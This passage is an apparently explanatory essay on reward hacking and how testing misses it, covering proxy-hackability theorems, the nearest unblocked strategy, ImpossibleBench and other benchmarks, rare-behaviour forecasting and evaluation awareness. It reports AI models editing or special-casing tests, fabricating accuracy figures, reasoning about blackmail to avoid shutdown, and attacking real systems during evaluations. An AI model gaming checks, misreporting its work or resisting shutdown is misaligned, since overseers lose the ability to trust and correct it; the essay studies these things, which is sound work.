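| Cover the sensor | 10 | 0 |

Cleaning earns 8 rather than 10 because the robot always misses a little dust. If it switches from cleaning to covering the sensor, it gains 2 points on the proxy and loses all 8 points of true reward, so the proxy is hackable. This definition applies to any pair of policies, whereas Arbital's unforeseen maximum concerns the policy with the highest score. Skalse and colleagues wanted the definition to cover training that stops short of the maximum, because nobody can predict which policies training will pass through.

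Their main theorem covers agents that may act at random, with any probabilities. Unless the true reward is the same for every policy, a proxy is unhackable across all such policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. A designer who wants a completely safe proxy would therefore need one as good as the true reward, or one that teaches the robot nothing.

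Randomness matters because it adds policies between the fixed ones. Suppose the robot can do nothing, clean the whole room, or clean only the half that the sensor faces. Doing nothing scores 0 on both the proxy and the true reward, and cleaning the whole room scores 8 on both. Cleaning half the room also scores 8 on the proxy, but its true reward is only 4. If these are the only three policies, the proxy is unhackable, because no switch between them raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. But suppose the robot can also choose at random each day, with a 90% chance of cleaning the whole room and a 10% chance of doing nothing. This policy averages 7.2 on both measures. Switching from it to cleaning half the room every day raises the proxy score to 8 and lowers the true reward to 4, so the proxy is now hackable.

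Skalse and colleagues narrowed the set of policies in two ways, first to those that come close to the best possible score and then to those that are almost free of randomness. The theorem still applied in both cases.

The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies. If at least two of the policies lead to different behaviour, some unhackable proxy always exists that isn't constant and doesn't just copy the true ranking. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. If the reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. Roughly, a designer can leave things out if together they matter no more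 than any single thing included.

The main theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, however unlikely the agent is to find it and however small the loss. The definition also counts pairs in which the better behaviour scores badly. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would undervalue this. They stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. The theorem shows that a designer can't rule out exploits by refining the proxy, but it doesn't predict how often agents will find them.

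### Banning one strategy at a time

Suppose the designer forbids the robot to cover its sensor. The robot can still sweep dust to a spot the sensor does not face. Doing so scores 9 on the proxy, one point more than cleaning scores, but is worth only 1. A robot that maximises its score will therefore still not clean the room.

Yudkowsky calls this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. When a designer rules out the strategy a search favours, the next-best option is often a close variant that the prohibition does not cover, because the variant scores well for the same reason. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage, but as it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it plans to give them cocaine instead.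 They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it starts to research a new one. They forbid it to administer drugs at all, and it considers paying people to administer them.

After enough patches, the AI in the story goes back to taking out the garbage, and the programmers think they have solved the problem. Then it becomes able to alter brains directly. A period without unwanted behavior after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete, since the agent may just be unable to carry out the next strategy yet.

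The entry gives three conditions for the problem to recur. The agent must choose actions for their results, or search in some other way that can find a substitute. The environment must be too complicated for anyone to check every nearby option. The designer must lack an exact definition of success.

Patching ends when one of these conditions fails. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who wants to keep a program out of the central square can check that no other square serves the same purpose. Chess is too large to check this way, but the rules define checkmate exactly, so a program that aims for checkmate needs no list of forbidden moves. A weak chess program with a less exact aim might still need such a list. If it keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some odd reason and the programmer forbids this, it may move the queen to the left edge instead.

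Patching works for the cleaning robot too, if the table and the sweeping trick together form a complete list. Once the designer has banned covering and sweeping, cleaning has the highest score. The designer could also give the robot a better brush. If cleaning then earned 9.5 on both measures, the robot would have no reason to sweep dust out of view, even without a ban. An agent that maximises its score uses an exploit only if it scores higher than the intended task, so making that task easier can remove the incentive for several exploits at once.

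*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave language models programming tasks in which the tests contradicted the written description. The models were told to follow the description when the two conflicted, so any model that passed the tests must have cheated. Some edited the tests. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer it expected, or that gave different answers to the same question on different calls.

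Zhong and colleagues then made the tests read-only. This worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. But models such as GPT-5 and o3 used a variety of methods, most of which did not require editing the tests. A patch that nearly stops one agent from cheating can therefore leave another with many ways to do it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the Arbital entry that nobody sensible would build a system that maximises a fixed goal minus a list of penalties. He thought such a design "looks totally doomed", so the argument counts against that design and not against AI in general. He was right that developers have other methods, such as training on human judgements. But developers do patch individual exploits as they find them, and OpenAI describes this as a constant effort that still misses some.

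### What an objective leaves out

An agent can also do harm without finding a trick, if its objective omits something people value that requires the same resources as the things the objective includes.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The agent's objective includes only some of these attributes.

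Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Each is given a number, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of these numbers can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents people's limited attention. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and quality.

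Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the site begins with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue or quality. If the system shifts attention gradually, treating each pair evenly, the figures work out like this:

| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | What the system maximises | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
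| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For the first half of the process, the system does what the designers hoped, and total value rises. It then keeps going and leaves the site worse off than at the start. The system takes attention away from diversity only because its objective doesn't reward keeping it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. They also prove that if, broadly, each further trade harms people more than the last, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, continued optimisation eventually pushes total value below any given level. This holds whichever attributes the designers included and whatever algorithm the agent uses.

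These assumptions do not fit every task. A robot that ignores a lamp can break it only once, and many things that people value do not compete with a clean floor. The result also holds only if the agent keeps optimizing after the gains become small, so it fits a recommendation system that runs for years much better than a robot that stops when the floor is clean.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to require the agent to leave every unmentioned attribute as it was, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. This is hard because the designer has to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The other is to revise the objective regularly so that it always covers whatever matters most at the time. For example, a designer who looked at the website midway could have stopped the system at a total of 20.

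In the model, regularly revising the agent's objective works only if the agent doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and doesn't hinder people who want to change its objective. The speed condition is hard for current agents to meet. OpenAI's agents filled their second message board within hours, before the people responsible realised it existed.

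### How contracts cope with gaps

People have long had to give instructions that cannot cover everything. Economists call this a principal–agent problem: a principal, such as an employer, wants an agent, such as an employee, to act on the principal's behalf. The ideal solution would be a complete contract, which specifies what the agent will receive for every action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that economists and lawyers gave up on complete contracts decades ago. People can't imagine every situation, writing them all down costs too much, and courts can't verify some of the relevant facts.

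Contracts that look complete usually aren't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. They think rewards for AI have gaps for much the same reasons, and call misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models. A complete contract for a language model would have to specify the right reward for every possible answer to every possible prompt.

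The comparison also suggests that rewarding everything measurable can be a mistake. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Economists have shown that a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers of a self-driving car may need to reward speed less than they could, because they can't reliably reward courtesy to other drivers.

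Incomplete contracts still work fairly well between people, because courts and shared norms supply the missing terms. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box carried across a room, under a contract that doesn't mention vases. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, while a robot rewarded the same way knocks it over. The worker knows that the employer could deduct the cost of the vase, that clumsy workers lose jobs, and that people would blame them for the damage.

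Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that designers could build these norms into an AI as a fixed list. Avoiding the vase is usually right, but perhaps not if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need. Even then, it may be right if the vase is sacred to those patients. They argue that an AI would instead need some way to consult the norms of the people around it, as a worker does.

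In 2018 this was a distant prospect, but current language models know a great deal about human norms and could explain why a mover should avoid the vase. Contracts also rely on penalties, however. A worker who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, whereas an agent in training loses nothing unless the grader checks for the damage. Claude Mythos 5 attacked targets even where it could say that this would harm real people, so it had the knowledge to fill the gap in its instructions but did not act on it.

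### Rules that also exclude good solutions

A designer who can't list every bad strategy could instead list the good ones and forbid everything else. If the robot may only clean the room or do nothing, its proxy is unhackable. But this rule also forbids good strategies that the designer hasn't thought of. Suppose the robot could use the ventilation to remove the dust, and this method scored 9 on both measures, which is better than ordinary cleaning. The rule would prevent the robot from using it.

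The ventilation method and sweeping dust out of view both score 9 on the sensor. If the designer bans only covering the sensor, the robot may use either. If the designer allows only approved methods, it may use neither. No rule based on the sensor score or on what the designer has already considered will allow the ventilation method but exclude the sweeping, so any such rule strict enough to exclude unforeseen harm will also exclude unforeseen solutions.

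This is the difficulty behind OpenAI's admission that finding shortcuts "can even be the desired behavior".

Restricting access interferes less with legitimate work than restricting methods, because a designer can often remove access that the honest approach doesn't need. For example, in experiments by Zhong and colleagues, agents did legitimate work just as well when they could read the tests but not change them. Entirely hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but it also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks, because programmers learn from tests what their code should do.

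### How far instructions help

A designer can also state the rule to a language model in words. In several experiments, the benefit of doing this varied widely with the task.

Zhong and colleagues compared four sets of instructions, all of which told the model not to modify the tests. The loosest told it to follow the description and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to contrive code that would pass. They also tried letting agents flag a faulty task for a person and end the run. The table gives the share of impossible tasks on which each model cheated.

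| Model and task | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short self-contained problems | Stricter wording | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-5, repairs to large software projects | Stricter wording | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, repairs to large software projects | Stricter wording | 55% | 50% |
| GPT-5, repairs to large software projects | Option to flag the task | 54% | 9% |
| o3, repairs to large software projects | Option to flag the task | 49% | 12% |

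Careful wording does not reliably solve the problem, despite the first result. The same kind of wording made little difference on realistic projects, perhaps because a contradiction is harder to notice among many files. Giving the agent an acceptable way to fail helped far more, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested a wider range of situations. Only three of their eight settings involved coding or a command line. In one of the others, a customer-service agent had to give each customer a link for rating its performance, and could improve its ratings by withholding the link from angry customers. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording sales that did not count. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least sometimes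 in most of the settings.

The researchers then told the models not to use the specific exploit available in each setting. This reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely done it before. Gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the programming settings. This is close to the best case for a list of prohibitions, because the researchers had built the exploits and could name each one exactly. They point out that people who deploy agents would not know every exploit in advance and should expect less benefit.

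They also gave models permission to skip a task they could not do. In a data-entry setting with one blank task file, this cut the rate of invented answers to below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. In the programming settings, a similar option helped the OpenAI and xAI models much more than the others.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested whether stating the goal would make prohibitions unnecessary in a simple grid-based boat race. The game gives points for crossing arrow tiles, and a hidden score measures whether the boat is completing laps. One version of the Qwen3 model averaged −9 on the hidden score when it wasn't told the goal and 22 when it was told to complete laps. But another version, trained to reason at length, averaged 48 without being told the goal.

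Çağatan and Zhao conclude that unclear instructions were not the main problem, because a capable model could work out the task from the grid. But the weaker model's visible score was also negative before it knew the goal, so it was not exploiting the reward very successfully. Much of its improvement may have come from the instruction clearing up its confusion.

Their training experiments are better evidence about exploits. In a different game, a short route crossed a forbidden square, and using it lost the agent points only when a supervisor was present. The researchers trained small language models on the visible score and added a prompt that encouraged them to explore other routes. The models explored more at first, but they settled on the forbidden route once they found that it raised their score, so the prompt only delayed the exploit. Training that rewards an exploit can evidently overcome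 a prompt that encourages alternatives.

In the largest reported effect, OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its commercial instructions and control software reduced compromised infrastructure more than a hundredfold compared with the brief, generic instructions it gives to research models. Because OpenAI changed the software as well as the wording, the figure does not show how much the wording contributed.

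Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a large group of agents. If one agent in ten would otherwise have broken into something, one in a thousand still will. Among 30,000 agents, that is about 30, and one of them may be able to show the others how.

Newer models seem to respond differently to wording. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave seven of the impossible repair tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of them edited the protected tests in ordinary runs, whether the instructions used the benchmark's wording or a stricter version that Zhang wrote. The wording mostly changed how the runs ended. Claude Fable 5.1 reported the problem to a person every time with the stricter version, but never in ordinary runs with the benchmark's wording.

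Agents edited the tests in only three runs, all after Zhang had added a forged notice that someone had authorised the edit. Each condition had at most seven runs, and Zhang counted only edits to the tests, so the study provides little evidence on whether the models cheated in ways that didn't require editing. Still, it suggests that a clear boundary can work well for current models, and that false permission may be a greater risk than loose wording.

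### Giving the purpose instead of a list

An agent that understood why a rule exists could apply it to cases the rule doesn't mention. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a blog post, describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, then a red one. The post proposes that the robot treat these prohibitions as examples and work out what they have in common. A reader replied that people do this without trying. A child whose grandfather shouts at them for breaking a white vase does not conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed.

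Any set of examples fits many rules. A robot might infer that it should not break vases, or only that it should not break them while someone is watching. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that explanations can influence which rule a model learns. They trained models on documents discussing how an AI should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models could learn different values from identical examples if they had first been trained on different documents. Similarly, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling a model that cheating was acceptable changed what else it learned from cheating.

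Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied in *Teaching Claude Why* whether Anthropic could reduce misconduct by teaching its models the reasons for good behavior. They used fictional dilemmas, such as one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on examples of good responses cut the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, and the rate fell to 3% when the same responses also included ethical reasoning.

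The researchers also trained a model to give advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. According to Clauday, 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. The model applied what it had learned to situations that looked different, as one would hope after teaching it a purpose. But refusing to blackmail someone is a fairly obvious moral choice. It is much less obvious whether an airline would object to a customer buying an upgrade to change a flight, and a model with excellent values could still get that wrong.

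In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account by Kutasov and colleagues, who were comparing kinds of training. One kind can generalise much better than another and still fail in many of the situations an agent will meet.

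An agent that reasons about the purposes of rules can also reason badly, as Mythos 5 did about whether its targets were real. If a model may set a rule aside when its purpose doesn't apply, it could use similar reasoning to justify breaking the rule. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, therefore ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well models would follow it.

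A rule like Microsoft's doesn't require anyone to list the ways around a restriction, and it gives the agent an acceptable way to fail, which helped a great deal in the experiments with GPT-5. But it also makes the agent less useful, because an agent that gives up at every apparent restriction will abandon some tasks it could have finished legitimately. This loss of usefulness is why Anthropic did not release the version of Mythos 5 that it had trained to accept failure.

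The rule against working around restrictions also helps only where a restriction exists. If nobody has written one about the dust sensor, a robot can cover the sensor without breaking any. To leave it alone, the robot would need the information that the designer installed it to find out whether the room was clean.

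## Why testing misses strategies nobody thought of

A designer who can't list every unwanted strategy can still run the agent and watch what it does. Ronald and Sipper argued in 2001 that designs with surprising behaviour need stricter testing than ordinary ones, because no theory predicts what they will do in untested cases.

Suppose a household robot has learned to hide dust under rugs. The test house may have bare floors, so the testers never see it do this. If there are rugs, the testers may check only the dust sensor, which reads low, and pass the robot. Or the robot may have learned to sweep properly whenever someone is in the room. Testing in more houses would help if the first house had no rugs, but not if the testers rely on the sensor or if the robot behaves differently when they are present.

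### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

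Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

For example, 3,000 runs without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, which still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. A behaviour with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has only about a 3% chance of appearing in 3,000 runs, but would occur about ten times in a million uses. Testers would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Thaman (2026), whose benchmark appears below, paid $5 to $50 per run to test agents built on leading models. At that price, 300,000 runs would cost between $1.5 million and $15 million.

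The rule also assumes that each run is an independent sample of the conditions the agent will meet in use, and test runs often aren't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task therefore often gives little new information. If 3,000 runs consist of 100 tasks repeated 30 times, and the task alone determines whether the agent misbehaves, the testers have only 100 independent observations. If they see no misbehavior, they can conclude only that its rate is below about 3%.

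*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, all released by the end of 2025, on multi-step jobs such as tracing a fault through server logs or making a program run faster. Each job had an honest solution, unlike the impossible tasks that Zhong and colleagues used. Each also had shortcuts, such as a file of precomputed answers that the instructions did not mention. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 exploited a shortcut in 0% of runs, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9%, the highest. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's base model but learned mainly from examples instead of reinforcement learning.

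For the two Claude models with no exploits, Thaman calculated an upper limit of 1.3% on the exploit rate. Thaman then made the jobs harder, with more data, tighter time limits and some decoys, but left the shortcuts unchanged. All 13 models exploited the shortcuts more often. Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose to 1.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose to 1.8%, which is above the 1.3% limit. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, but it is unlikely that all 13 rates would rise by chance.

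Longer jobs also led to more exploits, which were rare when an agent had to complete one or two linked steps and rose sharply at five. Thaman's explanation is that the fifth step is the first whose result the agent cannot check for itself, which makes faking it more attractive. A test made up of short, easy tasks can find no exploits because it never gives the agent a task where cheating would help.

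### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Testers who can't do 300,000 runs may still be able to get more information from each one. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, but an ordinary safety test gives it each prompt once and records whether it misbehaved. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the probability that each prompt makes the model misbehave. A prompt that does so once in 10,000 tries is more worrying than one that does so once in a billion, although both will almost certainly pass an ordinary test.

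They then measure how this probability grows as they look at rarer and more dangerous prompts. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability of misbehaviour that only the worst 1 in *n* prompts reach. Drawing on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, they assume that for large *n*

$$-\log Q(n) \approx A\,n^{-d}$$

where *A* and *d* are constants. On a suitable graph this is a straight line. They fit the line to the ten worst prompts in the test and extend it to larger numbers.

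Here is an invented example. Suppose that testers try 1,000 prompts and measure the first two probabilities in the table.

| Prompts | Probability of misbehaviour | How the testers know |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | 32% | Forecast |

The measured probabilities are 10<sup>−4</sup> and 10<sup>−2</sup>. The exponent halved when the number of prompts grew tenfold, so it is forecast to halve again with each further tenfold increase, to −1 and then to −0.5. No prompt in the test worked more than about one time in a hundred, but the developer has reason to expect prompts that work about a third of the time.

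Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. In tests of whether people could get instructions for making dangerous substances, they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and across these tests the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

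Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour closer to an agent's unwanted strategies. They wrote 100,000 descriptions of jobs and personalities for a model and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points on the questions that matter most, where nothing in the small test had made the bad answer the more likely one. They acknowledge that what a model picks from two options may not match what it does when it can act freely.

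The forecasts depend on strong assumptions. They assume that test prompts come from the same source as prompts in real use, which stops being true if users find new applications or attackers adapt. The test must also be large enough to include the beginning of the dangerous tail. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, whereas a popular model receives billions a day.

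Estimating small probabilities takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when each was sent once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was sent 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious model, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

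To avoid asking 10,000 times, they altered each model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sampled answers from that, and corrected for the alteration:

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here *k* is the number of samples, *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions give to answer *x*<sub>i</sub>, and *h* is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers in 500 samples, and the original is a thousand times less likely to give each one. The estimated rate for the original is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates this low from 500 samples. But they found that innocuous rewording of a request could change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide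 to the rate for another.

These methods help when a developer knows which behaviour to worry about but not how often it will happen. They can't forecast a strategy nobody has thought of, because both need a program that checks whether an answer shows the behaviour. For the household robot, someone would first have to think of looking under the rugs.

### Deciding whether a result is correct

In software engineering, a test oracle is the procedure that decides whether a result counts as correct. Many programs have no oracle that is both reliable and easy to use, which is known as the oracle problem. A program that multiplies numbers is easy to check against a calculator. A sorting program is also easy to check, if the tester remembers to confirm that the output contains the same numbers as the input. The researchers who got an empty list from GenProg had checked only the order.

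An agent that has to write a report or speed up a program could succeed in many ways, so testers can't rely on a stored answer that covers them all. They check for signs of success instead, which they choose by imagining how someone would do the job. If the agent uses a strategy they didn't foresee, the test can give the wrong result, either passing an agent that hasn't done the job or failing one that has.

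One of Thaman's tasks shows how a score can be too high. The agent had to prepare data, train a statistical model on it and report the model's accuracy. A checker looked for three accuracy figures in the report and for a model file. A DeepSeek-R1-Zero agent made up plausible figures and submitted an empty file, and the checker passed them. Thaman caught this only because a second checker, that the agent couldn't access, recomputed the results on hidden data.

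Thaman recorded cheating separately from correctness, because an agent can get the right answer by cheating, for example by copying it from a file of precomputed answers. Fixed rules searched each run's log for signs of cheating, such as reading a forbidden file. To test the rules, Thaman read 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. By the rule of three, though, up to 6% of all unflagged runs could still contain one, which is higher than the measured exploit rate for eight of the 13 models. Thaman describes the reported rates as lower bounds and warns that the rules may not recognise new kinds of exploit.

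Other scores are too low because the test marks good answers wrong. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was a standard measure of language models for years. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so an honest model can't score much above 93%. A model that scored 98% would probably have learned the faulty answer key. The airline test that marked Claude Opus 4.5 down for upgrading customers had a similar problem, at least if the airline would have welcomed the upgrades.

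Broken test tasks matter more as agents improve. If 2% of a test's tasks are broken, this hardly affects a comparison between agents that succeed 40% and 60% of the time, but the test can't show that any agent is 99% reliable. METR cites broken tasks as one reason it doesn't report how long a task agents can complete 99% of the time.

METR usually estimates a model's time horizon at a 50% success rate. To do this, it runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks. Language models, keyword searches and people flag runs that look like reward hacking, and several human reviewers then check those runs and decide the scores.

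With GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended on how METR scored the runs that involved cheating. METR (2026) calculated the estimate in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The lowest figure puts the model about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work without it. Counting it as success gives credit for work the agent didn't do. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have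 been most informative.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but based this on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress. By November, METR was describing the problem as general in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

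Better checks help. Thaman repeated the benchmark with protected grading files, stricter checks on answer format, and less access to files the agent didn't need. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). These measures block exploits that somebody has already seen or can guess. Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models get better at finding subtler exploits.

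### When the agent can tell it is being tested

An agent may also behave differently because it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to notice that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". It is part of situational awareness, the ability to know and use facts about oneself and one's circumstances.

METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. In the 2026 incidents, Claude models that were breaking into real systems wrote that they were in a simulation. So current models consider whether a situation is a test, but they can get the answer wrong. A model that mistakes the real world for a test may do things it would otherwise avoid.

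It is harder to show that models recognise tests reliably, or that they act on that recognition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could make AI systems hard to control, including situational awareness, reward hacking and deception. Three of the reviewers independently rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. No study got the top rating for carrying over to real use.

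The evidence on situational awareness was the most divided. Three of the six studies found signs of it and three found evidence against it, and the reviewers considered one of the positive studies too weak to count for much. A model may recognise a well-known test from its training data without noticing that it is being tested. In the strongest study, Phuong and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two, and the models failed the tasks. The reviewers therefore rated situational awareness "weakly implausible", though more generous scoring could reverse that. They rated the evidence for several other properties, including deception and reward hacking, "weakly plausible".

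Uuk and colleagues intended these labels to describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. The review covers only models available up to mid-2025. METR's observations of GPT-5.6 Sol are a year newer, so the negative result for older models is weak evidence about current ones. But METR did not run a controlled comparison, and a model can notice a test without behaving differently because of it. To measure the effect of noticing, researchers have to change the clues that suggest a test while keeping the task the same. When Anthropic did this by replaying the 2026 incidents, clearer signs that the internet was real had little effect on what Claude Mythos 5 did. In that case, the model's belief that it was in a test seems to explain less of its behavior than one might expect.

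If models can recognise tests, good results become harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It said it might become more concerned if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

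The simplest explanation is that both developers fixed some of their training, as they had said they were trying to do. METR argues that outsiders can't confirm this by counting cases of cheating. Finding out whether cheating has become rarer or only harder to see would take close access to a developer's internal systems. Taken too far, METR's argument would make any result a bad sign, whether cheating rose or fell. It is more convincing as a reason to want a second kind of evidence, such as records of the model's reasoning that the developer has not trained the model to tidy up.

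### Realism and containment

A realistic test is harder for an AI to recognise as a test, and its results are more likely to carry over to deployment, but the incidents of 2026 showed how dangerous realistic tests can be.

UK AISI had given its agents internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It is now building finer network controls into its simulated networks and will require staff to justify internet access each time. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

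These decisions were sensible after agents had attacked real organisations, but they also limit what tests can reveal. Customers use agents that browse, send messages and install software, and a sealed test can't show what those agents will do to real websites and people. AISI saw an agent try to manipulate real people in this way during a test with open internet access, and wrote that it had never seen this before.

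Simulating the outside world can reveal some behaviour that a contained test would miss. Järviniemi and colleagues reproduced much of Mythos 5's behaviour in a simulated version of the AISI test without putting anyone at risk. But they already knew what had happened, so they knew which parts of the world to include. A designer who hasn't foreseen a strategy may well leave out whatever it depends on, such as a software maintainer for the agent to deceive.

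In some of Anthropic's simulations, another language model makes up the results of the agent's actions, so the designers don't have to prepare everything in advance. This allows more surprises, but the invented world is also likely to contain inconsistencies that a capable agent can notice. In every run of Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises where the model did harm, it correctly believed that at least part of the situation was fake.

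Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards to run hacking tests in a sandbox that can reach only the model itself, and to verify this before each evaluation. They should also confirm that every task has a solution, since agents tend to look elsewhere when it doesn't. They should tell the agent "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because if the second statement turns out to be false, the agent may start to doubt that anything it sees is real.

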